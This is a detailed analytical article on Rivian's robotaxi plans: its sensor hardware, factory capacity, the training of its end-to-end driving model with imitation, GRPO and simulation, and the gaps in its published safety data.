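The case against a single lidar is strongest in cities. A robotaxi turning across traffic has to judge a fast car approaching from the side, and one pulling away from the curb may have a child or a cyclist right beside it. The R2 would have to rely on cameras and radar in both cases, and cameras are weakest at night. A single lidar also has no backup, so Rivian must prove that the car can reach a safe stop if the lidar fails. These objections matter less on a freeway, so the sensor set looks better suited to eyes-off driving for private owners than to a taxi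 service in San Francisco.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle to adding more lidars. In September 2026 Chip Newcom, Rivian's vice president of investor relations, put the price of the lidar at "a few hundred dollars", down from thousands or even tens of thousands several years ago, Lambert reported. If Rivian added three more at $500 each, they would cost $1,500 per car, or $15 million for 10,000 robotaxis, excluding fitting and testing. This is small compared with an investment of up to $1.25 billion.

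The better argument for keeping one lidar is that the robotaxis would match the cars Rivian sells to everyone else. Customers' cars wouldn't collect data from extra side lidars, so Rivian would have to gather it with its own test fleet. Side lidars would also complicate converting the ordinary R2s in Uber's first round of purchases, if those come with a single lidar.

### When the new hardware reaches cars

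In December 2025, Rivian said that the third-generation platform would go into R2s from late 2026 and that the first R2s would come without it. Rajagopalan reported that the chip worked as intended and that Rivian was already testing it in vehicles. As expected, the R2 launched without lidar in June 2026.

A lidar-equipped R2 that looked close to a production car appeared near Rivian's headquarters around the end of June. Lambert and colleagues at Electrek guessed from this that customers would get the car within a few months. But Newcom said at an investor conference on 29 September that the current schedule is for employees to get it in late 2026 and customers in 2027, without saying when in 2027.

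Lambert observed that "late 2026" still technically holds, but only for Rivian's staff. Most people who heard the original promise probably thought it meant customers, so this seems to be a delay of at least a few weeks and possibly close to a year.

Rivian normally gives cars to employees first, so this step by itself is little evidence of the state of the hardware. It did the same with the ordinary R2, reporting the first employee deliveries in its first-quarter results and expecting deliveries to outside customers to follow within weeks. A gap of many months between employee and customer deliveries of the lidar version would suggest that Rivian had found something to fix or couldn't get enough parts.

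By late October Rivian still had no date for delivering cars with lidar or RAP1 to customers. Castillo reported that it was telling buyers that postponing their delivery or paying for Autonomy+, its driver-assistance package, wouldn't guarantee them one. Meanwhile, test cars with lidar were collecting data. As of 5 December, Rivian doesn't appear to have announced a first delivery to an employee. It has scheduled a second autonomy event for 9 December in San Francisco, where Castillo expects it to say which versions of the R2 will get lidar and when people can order them.

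The 2028 target leaves some room for this delay. If customers start getting the hardware in July 2027, Rivian would have about six months of customer use to learn from before a launch in January 2028, or 17 months before one in December 2028. If deliveries start at the end of 2027, the longer period would shrink to about a year. Employees' cars and test vehicles can reveal many faults before then, but tens of thousands of customers will also drive through heat, salt and potholes that a small fleet may not encounter. Some faults, such as connectors working loose, can also take about a year of use to appear.

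### R2 production in Illinois

Rivian builds all its vehicles in Normal, Illinois. It made 19,751 in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and raised the low end of its full-year delivery forecast to 67,000, according to *R2 becomes Rivian’s top seller as construction progresses at $5B Georgia plant* (Hansen, 2026).

Rivian doesn't publish separate delivery figures for the R2, but it was the best seller of the company's four models, so it must account for more than a quarter of the 19,248 deliveries, or at least 4,813 cars. Total deliveries rose by 6,047 from the year before, when there was no R2. Unless the older models sold better than they had in 2025, Rivian delivered more than 6,000 R2s in the quarter.

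When deliveries began on 9 June, Rivian was aiming for 20,000 to 25,000 R2s by the end of the year, according to *Rivian begins R2 deliveries* (Popa, 2026). If it delivered 9,000 by the end of September, it would need to deliver at least 11,000 more in the last three months. That would be a steep increase, but not an unusual one for a factory still raising output of a new model.

The Illinois factory will be able to build up to 155,000 R2s a year, according to EVMagz. At that rate, building 10,000 would take less than four weeks, so assembly capacity is unlikely to delay the first robotaxis.

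Parts shortages could be a bigger problem. In July, Hansen (2026) warned of a looming chip shortage in *Rivian delivers more EVs as it launches R2 model*, and in October Rivian's finance chief spoke of rising memory costs. The new computer may be especially exposed because each RAP1 module has memory in the same package as the processors. Without the memory, Rivian can't finish the module, even if TSMC delivers the processors on time.

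### The Georgia factory

Rivian plans to build the robotaxis in Georgia, at a $5 billion factory east of Atlanta. It announced the factory in 2021, later put the project on hold and has since restarted it. In 2026, Rivian raised the planned capacity of the first phase to 300,000 vehicles a year. It expects the first payment from a $4.5 billion federal loan for the factory in early 2027.

The factory was still under construction in August, when WSB-TV's *Channel 2 gets an exclusive look at Rivian’s new East Coast headquarters* (2026) gave 2028 as the rollout date. The robotaxi launch is planned for the same year, so the factory could supply the first cars if it opens in January, but almost certainly not if it opens in December.

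New factories also start slowly. Rivian began making customer vehicles in Illinois in September 2021 and finished only 1,015 that year and 24,337 in 2022. The Georgia factory should do better, since Rivian will have been building the R2 for about two years by then. But Rivian would still have to train workers and check equipment there before anyone should trust the factory to build a car whose backup brakes have to work without a driver.

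The 2028 launch will therefore probably depend on cars from Illinois, perhaps the ordinary R2s in Uber's first round of purchases. A few months' delay in Georgia needn't stop a small service from opening, but it would matter much more for the 10,000 robotaxis that follow and for the plan to reach 25 cities by 2031.

The expansion in Georgia also depends on consumer demand, as Hansen noted. Rivian intends the factory for the R2 and two related models, the R3 and R3X. An order for 10,000 cars would fill only about 3% of the first phase's capacity for one year. If private buyers lose interest in the R2, Uber's order can't keep the factory busy, and each robotaxi would have to cover more of the factory's costs.

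### From 10,000 R2s to 10,000 robotaxis

With the standard sensor set, 10,000 robotaxis need 110,000 cameras, 50,000 radars, 10,000 lidars and 20,000 RAP1 chips, not counting spares. They also need the backup systems and interiors that withstand constant passenger use. Motor1 expects hard-wearing, easily cleaned cabins, and cooling and charging equipment that can run almost nonstop.

Rivian could install this equipment on the main production line or in a separate workshop. The main line is cheaper per car once the process works, but every robotaxi-only part complicates the production of ordinary R2s. A workshop avoids that problem and suits a small first batch. Waymo and the manufacturer Magna install Waymo's system in finished vehicles at a dedicated plant in Mesa, Arizona.

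To convert 10,000 cars in a year of 250 working days, a workshop would have to finish 40 a day. If each car took ten hours of labor, a figure invented for illustration, the work would need about 50 people on eight-hour shifts, which is not many for a carmaker. Testing may take longer than fitting the parts. Someone has to align the sensors on every car, because a camera that points one degree off would misplace an object 100 meters away by about 1.7 meters. The backup systems also need testing, for example by cutting the main power and checking that the car can still steer and brake.

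## Training the driving software

Rivian trains the neural network at the core of its driving software on recordings from customers' cars. The company has had suitable recordings only since mid-2024, when it launched its second-generation R1 vehicles.

### From hand-written rules to a learned model

Until about 2020, most self-driving systems had two main parts. The first found the objects around the car, classified them and estimated their speeds. The second, the planner, chose what the car would do by following rules that programmers had written. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe About Building a Car Company*, Scaringe compared the planner, with some simplification, to a long series of if/then statements.

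A rule for stopping at a red light is easy to write, but each exception needs another rule, such as when a police officer waves traffic through the red or the signal has lost power. The exceptions also interact, so a fix for one intersection can cause problems at another.

Rivian's first vehicles used this approach, with a front camera from Mobileye. Scaringe said the replacement shares no code or hardware with it. He told Stratechery that work on the new system started at "the beginning of 2021", right after the first vehicles launched, but at the December 2025 event he said it started in early 2022. Rivian began making customer vehicles in September 2021, so the later date fits better.

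A learned driving system develops its behavior through training rather than from rules written by programmers. Its neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values, and training changes them little by little until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Rivian trains its network end-to-end, meaning it adjusts everything between the raw sensor data and the driving decision together.

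The network takes in camera pixels, radar returns and, where the car has lidar, laser points. It merges them at an early stage into one internal picture of the surroundings. From that picture, Philbin explained in Coconote's transcript, it produces several outputs:

- the other road users nearby
- the space around the car that something already occupies
- a local map of the road
- trajectories, meaning paths the car could follow from here

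The trajectories matter most for point-to-point driving. Nick Carlevaris-Bianco, Rivian's senior director of perception, said the system has no explicit logic for stopping at a red light, according to InsideEVs' *I Got A Sneak Peek At Rivian's Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving* (2025). His team also didn't program it to handle speed bumps, but it slows down for them because the drivers in the recordings did.

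Most robotaxi companies also give the car a detailed map made in advance. Philbin called such maps expensive to make and hard to maintain, so Rivian's network builds its own map as the car drives. His argument is strong for a car sold across North America but weaker for a taxi service in two cities, where Rivian could afford to map every street.

### What owners' cars send back

By October 2026 Rivian was receiving more than 400,000 driving sequences a day, Philbin told TechCrunch. They come from tens of thousands of pickups, SUVs and delivery vans, according to *Rivian buys Third Dimension AI to simulate real-world driving scenes* (Dina, 2026). If 50,000 vehicles took part, each would send an average of about eight sequences a day. First-generation R1s contribute nothing because Scaringe considers their data worthless for the new system.

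Owners have to turn on external camera sharing before their cars send anything, and Rivian aggregates and anonymizes the clips (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian Acquires Third Dimension to Build AI Driving Simulations*).

The cars keep only a small part of their sensor data. Rivian's data recorder runs short programs called triggers, which detect particular events, such as a jaywalker, a driver running a red light or a large animal in the road. A more general trigger compares what the human driver did with the path the network would have taken.

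Suppose an owner swerves around a mattress on the freeway when the network had predicted that the car would go straight. The mismatch sets off a trigger, and the car saves the sensor data from before and after the swerve, tags and compresses it, and uploads it, preferably over Wi-Fi. If engineers want more examples of debris, they can send a new trigger to the fleet without waiting for the next software update.

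However, the recorder isn't triggered if the network doesn't detect the mattress and the driver doesn't react to it. Rivian can therefore fail to record some of the near misses it needs most.

Each clip also needs labels showing what was in the scene and where. Large models on Rivian's servers now add most of these labels, which costs far less than paying people to add them. The models are too slow to run in a car, but on a server they can take as long as necessary to process each clip and use later frames to identify what was in earlier ones. But if they repeatedly make the same mistake, the driving network will learn it too.

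### Learning to imitate, then to do better

The Large Driving Model's design is based on that of language models, which generate text one small piece, or token, at a time. Rivian's tokens are short pieces of a trajectory, which the model combines into a path. Rivian first trains the model to imitate human drivers, so that it assigns a high probability to what a driver did in a given scene.

The model learned bad habits from human drivers. Carlevaris-Bianco told InsideEVs that early versions accelerated hard when the road ahead was clear, rolled through stop signs and stopped partway into crosswalks. Rivian can leave the worst clips out of the training data, but if nearly everyone rolls through a stop sign, few good examples will remain.

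The next stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several actions and training makes the better ones more likely. Philbin gave the example of a stop sign, for which the model generated three trajectories. One slowed almost to a stop and rolled through, another stopped too early, and the third stopped just behind the line. The rolling stop was the most humanlike, and Philbin said "a lot of our Rivian data is kind of like that". A program that scores compliance with road rules ranked the third trajectory highest, and training then made similar trajectories more likely.

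The trade publication WardsAuto identified Rivian's method as group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for language models. For each scene, the model proposes a group of candidates, and a scoring program gives each one a reward. The method then calculates each candidate's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is than the rest of its group:

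advantage = (candidate's reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane on a two-way street in San Francisco, and the model proposes four maneuvers. The rewards below are invented.

| Maneuver | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap, then pass | 8 | 7 | +1.4 |
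| Sit behind the van for several minutes | 2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Pass at once, very close to the van | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Pass at once, toward an oncoming car | −6 | −7 | −1.4 |

The mean reward is 1. The squares of the four differences from the mean average 25 (100 divided by 4), so the standard deviation, which is the square root of that average, is 5. Training makes the first maneuver much more likely in similar scenes, the second slightly more likely and the other two less likely.

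A candidate's advantage depends on the other candidates in its group. If the model had never proposed waiting for a gap, passing very close to the van would have had an advantage of about +0.4, and training would have encouraged it just because the group contained something worse. GRPO can only reinforce maneuvers the model already proposes, so the earlier imitation stage has to teach it at least some good ones.

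A model trained too heavily on rewards can also lose ordinary driving skills. A common remedy is a penalty that grows as the new model departs from the one trained by imitation. *PiDrive*, a Stanford course project that applied a version of GRPO to driving, used this penalty. A stronger penalty protects more of those skills but also preserves more of the earlier model's bad habits.

### Fitting the model into the car

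The Large Driving Model runs on Rivian's servers. Scaringe told investors and reporters that Rivian trains it there "before distilling the model back down into the vehicle" (Fortune, 2025).

In distillation, a large "teacher" model processes many scenes, and a smaller "student" learns to give the same answers. The student can often drive better than a model of the same size trained directly on the recordings, because the teacher has already filtered out some of their noise and bad driving habits. Waymo also uses teacher and student models, and Nvidia promotes a similar approach to carmakers, going from a large model in the cloud to a small one in the car.

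A student model usually doesn't learn all of its teacher's skill, and its average score may not show where it falls short. A student that makes the same choice as its teacher in 99.9% of all seconds of driving would still differ from it almost four times an hour. Most of those differences would be harmless, such as braking a little later, but rare scenes make up so little of the training that the student could do badly in them and still get an excellent score.

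Rivian therefore has to test the small model directly. The R2 robotaxi's computer is much more powerful than the one in today's R1s, so it can run a larger student model. That should help the robotaxi drive better, but it also means a good record in an R1 is only indirect evidence about the robotaxi's software.

### Turning recordings into a simulator

Even 400,000 clips a day contain few dangerous events. As a hypothetical example, suppose a certain kind of near miss happens once every 10 million miles, and 50,000 cars each drive 1,000 miles a month. The fleet would encounter it about five times a month. If 2% of those miles were in the two launch cities, San Francisco and Miami, Rivian would get about one example from them every ten months. Examples at night or in the rain would be even rarer.

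Rivian already had two ways to test software without letting it drive a customer's car. A simulator on Rivian's servers runs every release through millions of miles of scenarios from real roads. In apprentice mode, a new version runs in the background of customers' cars, and Rivian compares the software's choices with those of the driver and the previous version. Philbin said apprentice mode can cover tens of millions of miles.

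Apprentice mode is an open-loop test, because the software's choices don't affect what happens next. If the new version would have changed lanes and the driver didn't, the recording can't show whether the car behind would have made room. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car changes lanes, its camera views shift to match, and the software must respond to the result. Closed-loop testing is more useful for a car with no driver because small errors can build up as they would on the road.

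To make a closed-loop test from a recorded drive, a program first works out where each camera was in every frame. It then builds a three-dimensional scene that would produce the same images, with cars and pedestrians as separate objects that can move. It can then draw images of this scene from places the real car never went.

In October 2026 Rivian bought Third Dimension, a 15-person company based mostly in Britain that makes this kind of scene from ordinary footage. TechCrunch first reported the purchase, and Rivian didn't disclose the price. One founder, Tolga Kart, had worked on simulation for Tesla's Autopilot, and the other, Piotr Sokólski, had built simulators at the self-driving company Wayve, according to *Rivian buys Third Dimension to turn 400,000 daily clips into 3D sims* (Lambert, 2026). The company's product was originally for game studios and other customers.

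Philbin said engineers can move the cameras, shift other road users and change the light or weather. For example, a clip might show a child stepping out between two parked cars and the driver stopping in time. Rivian could make 200 tests from it by combining five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and ten moments for the child to appear.

Moving the cameras within a rebuilt scene may be just as useful. Most of Rivian's footage comes from R1s and delivery vans, whose cameras sit at different heights from the R2's. The rebuilt scene can show roughly what an R2 would have seen, so older recordings could still help train the robotaxi.

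Third Dimension's founders know this work well, and Rivian bought the company at least 14 months before the planned launch, which leaves time to use its technology. But Rivian has published no measurements of how closely its simulated drives match real ones, before or after the deal. Philbin's team looked at "a lot of different providers" first, which suggests it thought its own simulator needed considerable improvement.

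### How learned driving fails

A model trained only by imitation can drift into situations it has never practiced. At freeway speed, a steering error of half a degree moves a car almost 90 centimeters sideways over 100 meters, enough to bring it to the edge of its lane. Careful drivers rarely get into that position, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from familiar situations. Closed-loop training helps because the model can practice recovering from its own mistakes.

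Unusual events cause a similar problem even when the car is in the right place. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model that reasons about its actions, described current end-to-end systems as fragile in rare and safety-critical situations because they have so few examples to learn from. It concluded that a significant gap remained between those systems and robust Level 4 driving. The paper proposed training a model to reason about such scenes, so its criticism also helps promote its own product. Still, the shortage of examples is real, and Rivian is trying to address it with its triggers and simulator.

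Rewards can also leave out something important. The *PiDrive* project scored trajectories on staying within the drivable area, time to a possible collision, comfort, progress, following commands and keeping close to a reference path. A car that drives past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing might score well on nearly all of these, as long as no child is in the way. Rivian's scoring includes a database of road rules, which should penalize this, but only if the database contains the rule and the scoring program recognizes the bus.

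Rivian therefore still uses hand-written rules, but it has moved many of them from the car to training. Rules used in training make bad driving less likely but can't guarantee that the car avoids it.

A simulator can misrepresent both what the cameras would see and how other drivers would behave. When the simulated car moves two meters to the left, it may face the side of a truck that the real cameras never saw, and the program has to fill in the missing surface. Other drivers are harder to reproduce. If they repeat their recorded movements, a car behind will hit a simulated R2 that brakes earlier than the real one did. If software controls them instead, the R2 may learn to rely on drivers who are more polite than those in Miami. Browning (2026) writes in *Rivian buys UK AI startup to develop self-driving technology* that the simulated behavior of pedestrians and other road users also has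 to match reality for the results to be useful.

Rivian could detect this problem by using simulation to predict how often a new version will need help on certain streets, then having safety drivers count the interventions there. If each release improves in the simulator but needs just as many interventions on the road, the simulator is probably testing the wrong things. Outsiders can't make this comparison because Rivian publishes neither figure.

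Rivian is short of lidar data. In December 2026 almost none of the vehicles in its data fleet had lidar, since customers won't receive it until 2027. Scaringe expects lidar recordings to make the cameras more useful, because a lidar measurement can reveal whether a distant blur is a car, a person or a reflection.

For now, the network has to learn distances mostly from cameras and radar. It also needs to learn when lidar readings are unreliable, for example in a downpour, and it can't learn that from the R1 recordings. Miami's rainy season lasts from about May to October. If customers start getting lidar R2s in July 2027, Rivian would have recordings from their cars for only part of one rainy season before a January 2028 launch. Before a December 2028 launch, it would also have recordings from all of the next season.

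The amount of data should grow quickly once deliveries begin. If each car sends eight clips a day, 10,000 R2s with lidar would send 80,000. Rivian designed its network to accept new sensors, so it shouldn't have to start over, but it will have to retrain and retest the robotaxi software as the clips arrive.

### One model, or a model with separate checks

Developers disagree about whether a learned model should have final control over where the car goes. In a pure end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into driving commands, and no independent system can block a bad one. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks.

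Such a network can handle situations nobody thought to describe, as Rivian's did with speed bumps. It also keeps details that a list of objects would omit. A pedestrian who looks over one shoulder at the traffic may be about to cross, but a system that passes on only "pedestrian, standing still" loses that clue. The whole network can also improve at once as it gets more data, without a programmer revising thousands of rules.

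Waymo argues that this isn't enough for a car with no driver. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't undo a mistake by refreshing the page. Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they didn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. It has since described its alternative, a separate AI system in the car that checks every trajectory before the car follows it, and calls this design choice "non-negotiable" (Waymo, 2026).

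Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so its opinion deserves more weight than that of a company with no driverless miles. But Waymo benefits if regulators and the public accept its standard, as Axios pointed out, and the article contains no figures from Waymo's tests of pure end-to-end systems.

The two sides' methods overlap. Waymo also trains its main model end-to-end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explained that the model also outputs objects and road features in a form that other software can check. On the other side, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, conceded in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers can't just add data and hope the hallucinations go away.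 Nvidia told S&P Global that it runs an end-to-end model alongside a separate system built to safety standards.

A checker helps more when it makes different mistakes from the main model. As an invented example, suppose the model plans something dangerous once every 100,000 miles, and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker misses a dangerous plan once every 10 million miles. But if half of the dangerous plans involve something that neither can detect, such as a cyclist hidden by glare, it misses one about every 200,000 miles. A checker that relies on the same sensors and training data as the main model may therefore add much less safety than it seems to. A checker that is too cautious will also stop the car unnecessarily.

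Rivian has described a system between a pure end-to-end design and Waymo's, apparently closer to the former. InsideEVs reported that Rivian's model is end-to-end "with some structured guardrails too". Rivian hasn't explained what those guardrails are, whether they can overrule the model, or whether they use separate software to detect objects. Its network already produces a map and a list of road users that a checker could use, and its new chip can run up to four models at once, which leaves room for a checker.

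In point-to-point driving, the person at the wheel is the separate check on the driving model, so Rivian can release that feature without choosing a design for the checker. For the robotaxi, Rivian will have to choose a design early enough to test the checker and the driving model together, because a new version of either can change how often both fail at once.

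## From hands-free driving to no driver: how far Rivian has got

As of December 2026, every customer's Rivian still needs a driver who watches the road. The most advanced feature available to ordinary owners steers along marked lanes without the driver's hands on the wheel, but it doesn't stop for red lights. Rivian plans to have a driverless taxi in about two years.

### The planned steps

Rivian's roadmap has five steps, and each gives the car another part of the driver's job.

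| Step | What the car newly has to handle | Date promised | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free on mapped highways | Keeping its lane and distance where there is no cross traffic | 2025 | In owners' cars | In owners' cars |
| Universal Hands-Free | Most marked roads, with oncoming cars, cyclists and parked vehicles | Soon after the December 2025 event | In owners' cars | In owners' cars, now including the R2 |
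| Point-to-point driving | Traffic lights, stop signs, turns, merges and interchanges along a route | End of 2026 for selected owners, 2027 for all subscribers | In development | First invitations out; wider release still due in 2027 |
| Eyes-off driving | Watching the road by itself, and alerting the person in time if it needs help | Originally 2026 | Not available | Not available |
| Level 4 | Everything, including faults and emergencies | 2028 for robotaxis, private cars afterward | No robotaxi system tested yet | Due in late 2028; Rivian has announced no driverless tests |

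The first two steps arrived roughly on time, but the later ones have started to run late. Rivian had talked about adding support for traffic lights and stop signs to Universal Hands-Free in the third quarter of 2026. On the last day of that quarter, Castillo (2026) reported in *Rivian Point-to-Point “On Track” for Year End, Says Philbin* that his own R2 still didn't stop for a red light. Philbin, Rivian's head of autonomy, had just spoken at an investor conference without mentioning the feature.

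For 2026, Rivian also listed "On-Ramp to Off-Ramp", a feature that would merge onto a highway and take the correct interchanges until the exit. Owners don't seem to have received it as a separate release. In early 2025, Scaringe promised eyes-off highway driving in 2026, but that has slipped too.

Castillo expects Rivian to add traffic-light and stop-sign handling as part of point-to-point driving, with no smaller update first. Owners would then get lights, stop signs, turns and interchanges all at once. That may suit Rivian's software, since a model trained end-to-end learns all of these together. But problems would be harder to trace than if Rivian tried one new skill at a time on tens of thousands of cars.

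Rivian has also changed which vehicles it plans to make driverless first. At the December 2025 event, Scaringe said that Rivian's "initial focus" would be on personally owned vehicles, with ride-hailing as a further opportunity, according to Tech Brew's *Rivian spells out its autonomous driving vision*. By September 2026, Rivian planned to start with the robotaxi because, Philbin said, it works in a tighter operating domain. He expected Level 4 for private owners to follow soon after because most of the work is the same.

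He has a point about where the cars have to drive. A robotaxi can stay in a few neighborhoods and return to a depot every day, while a private owner might drive to a ski resort in a snowstorm. State law is another reason not to wait for eyes-off driving. Every state treats it differently, Castillo noted, and New York has no legal route for Level 3.

The new order has a drawback, though. Eyes-off freeway driving would be the first Rivian product in which the system, rather than the driver, has to notice every hazard. If Rivian launches it after the robotaxi or skips it, the robotaxi will be the first to take on that job, and will have to do it on city streets.

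In March, Rivian and Uber gave 2028 as the date for Level 4. By September the goal was late 2028, so a delay of even a few months would push the service into 2029.

### What owners can use now

Universal Hands-Free reached second-generation R1s in December 2025. It works on about 3.5 million miles of road in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek and Tech Brew reports from the launch event. Some accounts give 3.1 million miles, but that is too low, because Rivian's Canadian page gives more than 5.5 million kilometers (about 3.4 million miles).

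Drivers can switch on Rivian's newer system on 3.5 million miles of road, provided the lanes are clearly marked. This is a large expansion from the older Highway Assist, which works only on selected highways and offers assisted lane changes on about 134,000 miles (215,000 kilometers). The 3.5 million figure doesn't measure how well the car drives on those roads.

Universal Hands-Free won't stop or slow down for traffic lights or stop signs. If another car has already stopped at a light, the Rivian will normally brake for that car, so it can appear to be responding to the light. If the Rivian is first in line, the driver has to brake.

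If a five-mile city trip has 20 traffic lights, half of them are red, and the Rivian is first in line at half of those, the driver would have to brake for five lights. A driver who has just watched the car stop behind other cars might also be slow to react when there is no car to follow.

The system doesn't make turns or follow a route either. It changes lanes only on divided highways, and only after the driver uses the turn signal. A feature called Co-steer lets the driver move the car a little within its lane, to avoid a pothole for example, without switching the system off. Counting how often drivers switch the system off would therefore miss some of their corrections.

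Universal Hands-Free is part of Autonomy+, which costs $49.99 a month or a one-time $2,500. Rivian began charging for it in April 2026, after a free period. New cars come with a 60-day trial. The one-time price equals about 50 months of subscription, so it mainly suits owners who plan to keep the car for more than four years. Rivian says buyers keep the features for as long as it supports them on the hardware the car had at delivery, but this doesn't guarantee them features that need newer hardware.

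Tesla charges $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its supervised system. *Tesla FSD vs Rivian Autonomy+ Ahead of Autonomy & AI Day* (Castillo, 2026) calls FSD the best Level 2 system on sale. FSD already makes turns, stops for lights and follows a route, so Rivian's cheaper system is much less capable for now.

### What point-to-point driving adds

Besides handling intersections and turns, point-to-point driving changes lanes automatically along the route. The driver still has to watch the road.

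The first version of point-to-point driving can't start from park or park itself at the destination, and Philbin named parking lots as an example of a place where it won't work. Leaving them out of a first release is sensible because people walk in every direction there and few rules apply. A robotaxi can avoid some parking lots, but it still has to pull over in a safe place at both ends of every trip, which the first version won't do.

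Point-to-point hands-free driving doesn't depend on the delayed lidar hardware. In May 2026 Rivian's software chief, Wassym Bensaid, confirmed that the first R2s would get the feature without lidar (Alvarez, 2026, *Rivian R2 will support point-to-point hands-free driving, even without lidar*). Its success would therefore be little evidence of how well Rivian uses lidar.

Rivian gave journalists demonstration rides around its December 2025 event. Such rides can show that the car is able to stop at a light or make a turn, but are too short to show how reliably it does so. Rivian also chose the cars, the area and the employee at the wheel.

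Even a perfect day of demonstrations wouldn't rule out a system that is far from ready to drive alone. Suppose 20 journalists each rode for ten miles and nobody had to step in. A system that needed help once every 67 miles, on average, would still complete all 200 miles without help about one time in 20. The same system, driving 100 miles a day as a robotaxi, would need help more than once a day on average.

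Tesla's experience suggests that the remaining gap could be large. FSD has been able to drive from one parking spot to another since late 2024, Castillo wrote, but the version Tesla began releasing in November 2026 still requires the owner to watch the road. Rivian's first point-to-point release will do less than FSD did two years ago, yet Rivian hopes to run a driverless service in about two years. Rivian might move faster than Tesla, since it can learn from others and the robotaxi will have lidar.

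### Who gets early access

Rivian is releasing point-to-point driving through its invitation-only Autonomy Early Access Program, which opened in October 2026. Selected owners in California and Florida were to get the software in December, according to *Rivian Autonomy Early Access Brings Point to Point* (Castillo, 2026). The choice of states fits the robotaxi plan, since both launch cities are there.

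Rivian sent the first invitations on 16 November. As of 5 December, it doesn't appear to have announced that any car has received the software. Point-to-point driving will probably be the main subject of its second autonomy event, on 9 December.

To get in, owners need:

- an R2 or a second-generation R1
- a paid Autonomy+ subscription, since a free trial doesn't count
- a record of using Rivian's existing hands-free features often
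- a good safety score, which Rivian calculates from events such as collisions and forward-collision warnings
- a clean driving history, with no suspended license, no serious traffic offenses such as drunk driving, and no crashes that were the owner's fault

The participation agreement requires anyone else who drives the car to have a clean record too (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian Autonomy Early Access Invites Go Out, Terms Detailed*). Rivian also aims for a mix of regions and models, and checks every 30 days whether each participant still qualifies.

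Participants must use the new features every week, report problems, answer questions during drives and fill in a survey about once a month. Lambert noted that Rivian may also ask them to join interviews or focus groups. Rivian doesn't pay them, and they continue to pay for Autonomy+.

Rivian collects participants' precise location, footage from inside and outside the car, vehicle data and voice commands, and keeps all of it for up to five years after they leave. This should help Rivian a lot, because when a participant takes over, engineers can see what the car was doing and what the driver was looking at, and perhaps hear what the driver said about it.

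Choosing careful drivers is the responsible way to release unfinished software, but it makes the results harder to interpret. People with clean records probably have fewer crashes in any car, so a low crash rate in this group would be partly due to the drivers. Rivian shouldn't expect the same rate from the average subscriber, let alone from a car with no driver.

The size of the group also matters, but Rivian hasn't published it. Suppose 500 participants each drive 600 miles a month with the system on, for a total of 300,000 miles. A mistake that happens once every 1,000 miles would show up about 300 times a month, so Rivian would find it quickly. One that happens once every 10 million miles would take almost three years to appear, after the planned robotaxi launch. With 50,000 subscribers each driving the same distance, it would appear about three times a month.

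The wider release in 2027 therefore matters much more to the robotaxi than the early-access program does. Stumpf reported in *Rivian Is Inviting Owners To Beta Test Its New Point-To-Point Assisted Driving* that Rivian plans to expand the program rapidly, though it has set no deadline. If most subscribers are still waiting at the end of 2027, Rivian will have less than a year to find the rarer mistakes.

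### What outsiders can't see

Participants may not post about the new features, film them or describe them to anyone, even in a group chat. They need Rivian's written approval to speak to journalists. The agreement does allow them to report safety problems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety.

Rivian has understandable reasons for banning filming. Early software makes mistakes that later versions won't, and a video of one bad turn can circulate for years. The ban also gives drivers one less reason to show off or let the car get into trouble for a dramatic clip.

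But it cuts off the best source of independent evidence. Much of what people outside Tesla know about FSD comes from owners who filmed long drives, including the system's mistakes. Nobody can do that with Rivian's system yet. The cars will also share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to take part and won't be able to find out how well the system works.

Reports to NHTSA fill only a small part of this gap. They can show that something dangerous happened, but not how often it happens per mile, because the public doesn't know how many miles the participants drove. Ten complaints would be alarming over 100,000 miles but might be a very good record over 100 million.

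Rivian plans to eventually offer point-to-point driving on test drives of new cars, which would let shoppers and journalists try it on roads near a showroom. Journalists could learn more by driving the same difficult route many times, preferably at night and in the rain, and counting every intervention. Until then, uncut video of a drive at the December event would be useful if Rivian also reported how many attempts it had made.

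### Recalls, ratings and missing figures

Universal Hands-Free has been on public roads for a year, but there is still little independent evidence of how safe it is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, gave the 2026 R1S its Top Safety Pick+ award. The award mainly covers crash protection, headlights and automatic braking, and doesn't rate how well the car drives hands-free.

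A more relevant recall, in September 2025, covered about 24,000 R1s whose hands-free highway software could fail to recognize a vehicle ahead at low speed. Rivian fixed the fault with an over-the-air update. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to catch such an error, but a robotaxi would have to catch it with a separate check or a different sensor.

Other carmakers have also recalled driver-assistance software, so a single recall doesn't show that Rivian's system is worse than others. The fault also came before Universal Hands-Free. A later recall of 100,000 Rivian SUVs concerned the backup camera's display, so it isn't evidence about the driving software.

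In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Rivian reported that updates had contributed to a 70% increase in miles driven with its hands-free highway feature. Drivers may have used it more because they liked it, or just because it worked on more roads. The figure doesn't show how often they had to take over.

Rivian has not published:

- the average distance between interventions, for any version of the software
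- crashes per mile with the system on, compared with similar driving by people
- the share of point-to-point trips that the car completes without help
- separate results for San Francisco and Miami

Any one of these measures could be misleading on its own. For example, the distance between interventions would rise if Rivian tested mostly on easy freeways. Tracking them all on the same streets over time would show whether the software is improving fast enough for 2028.

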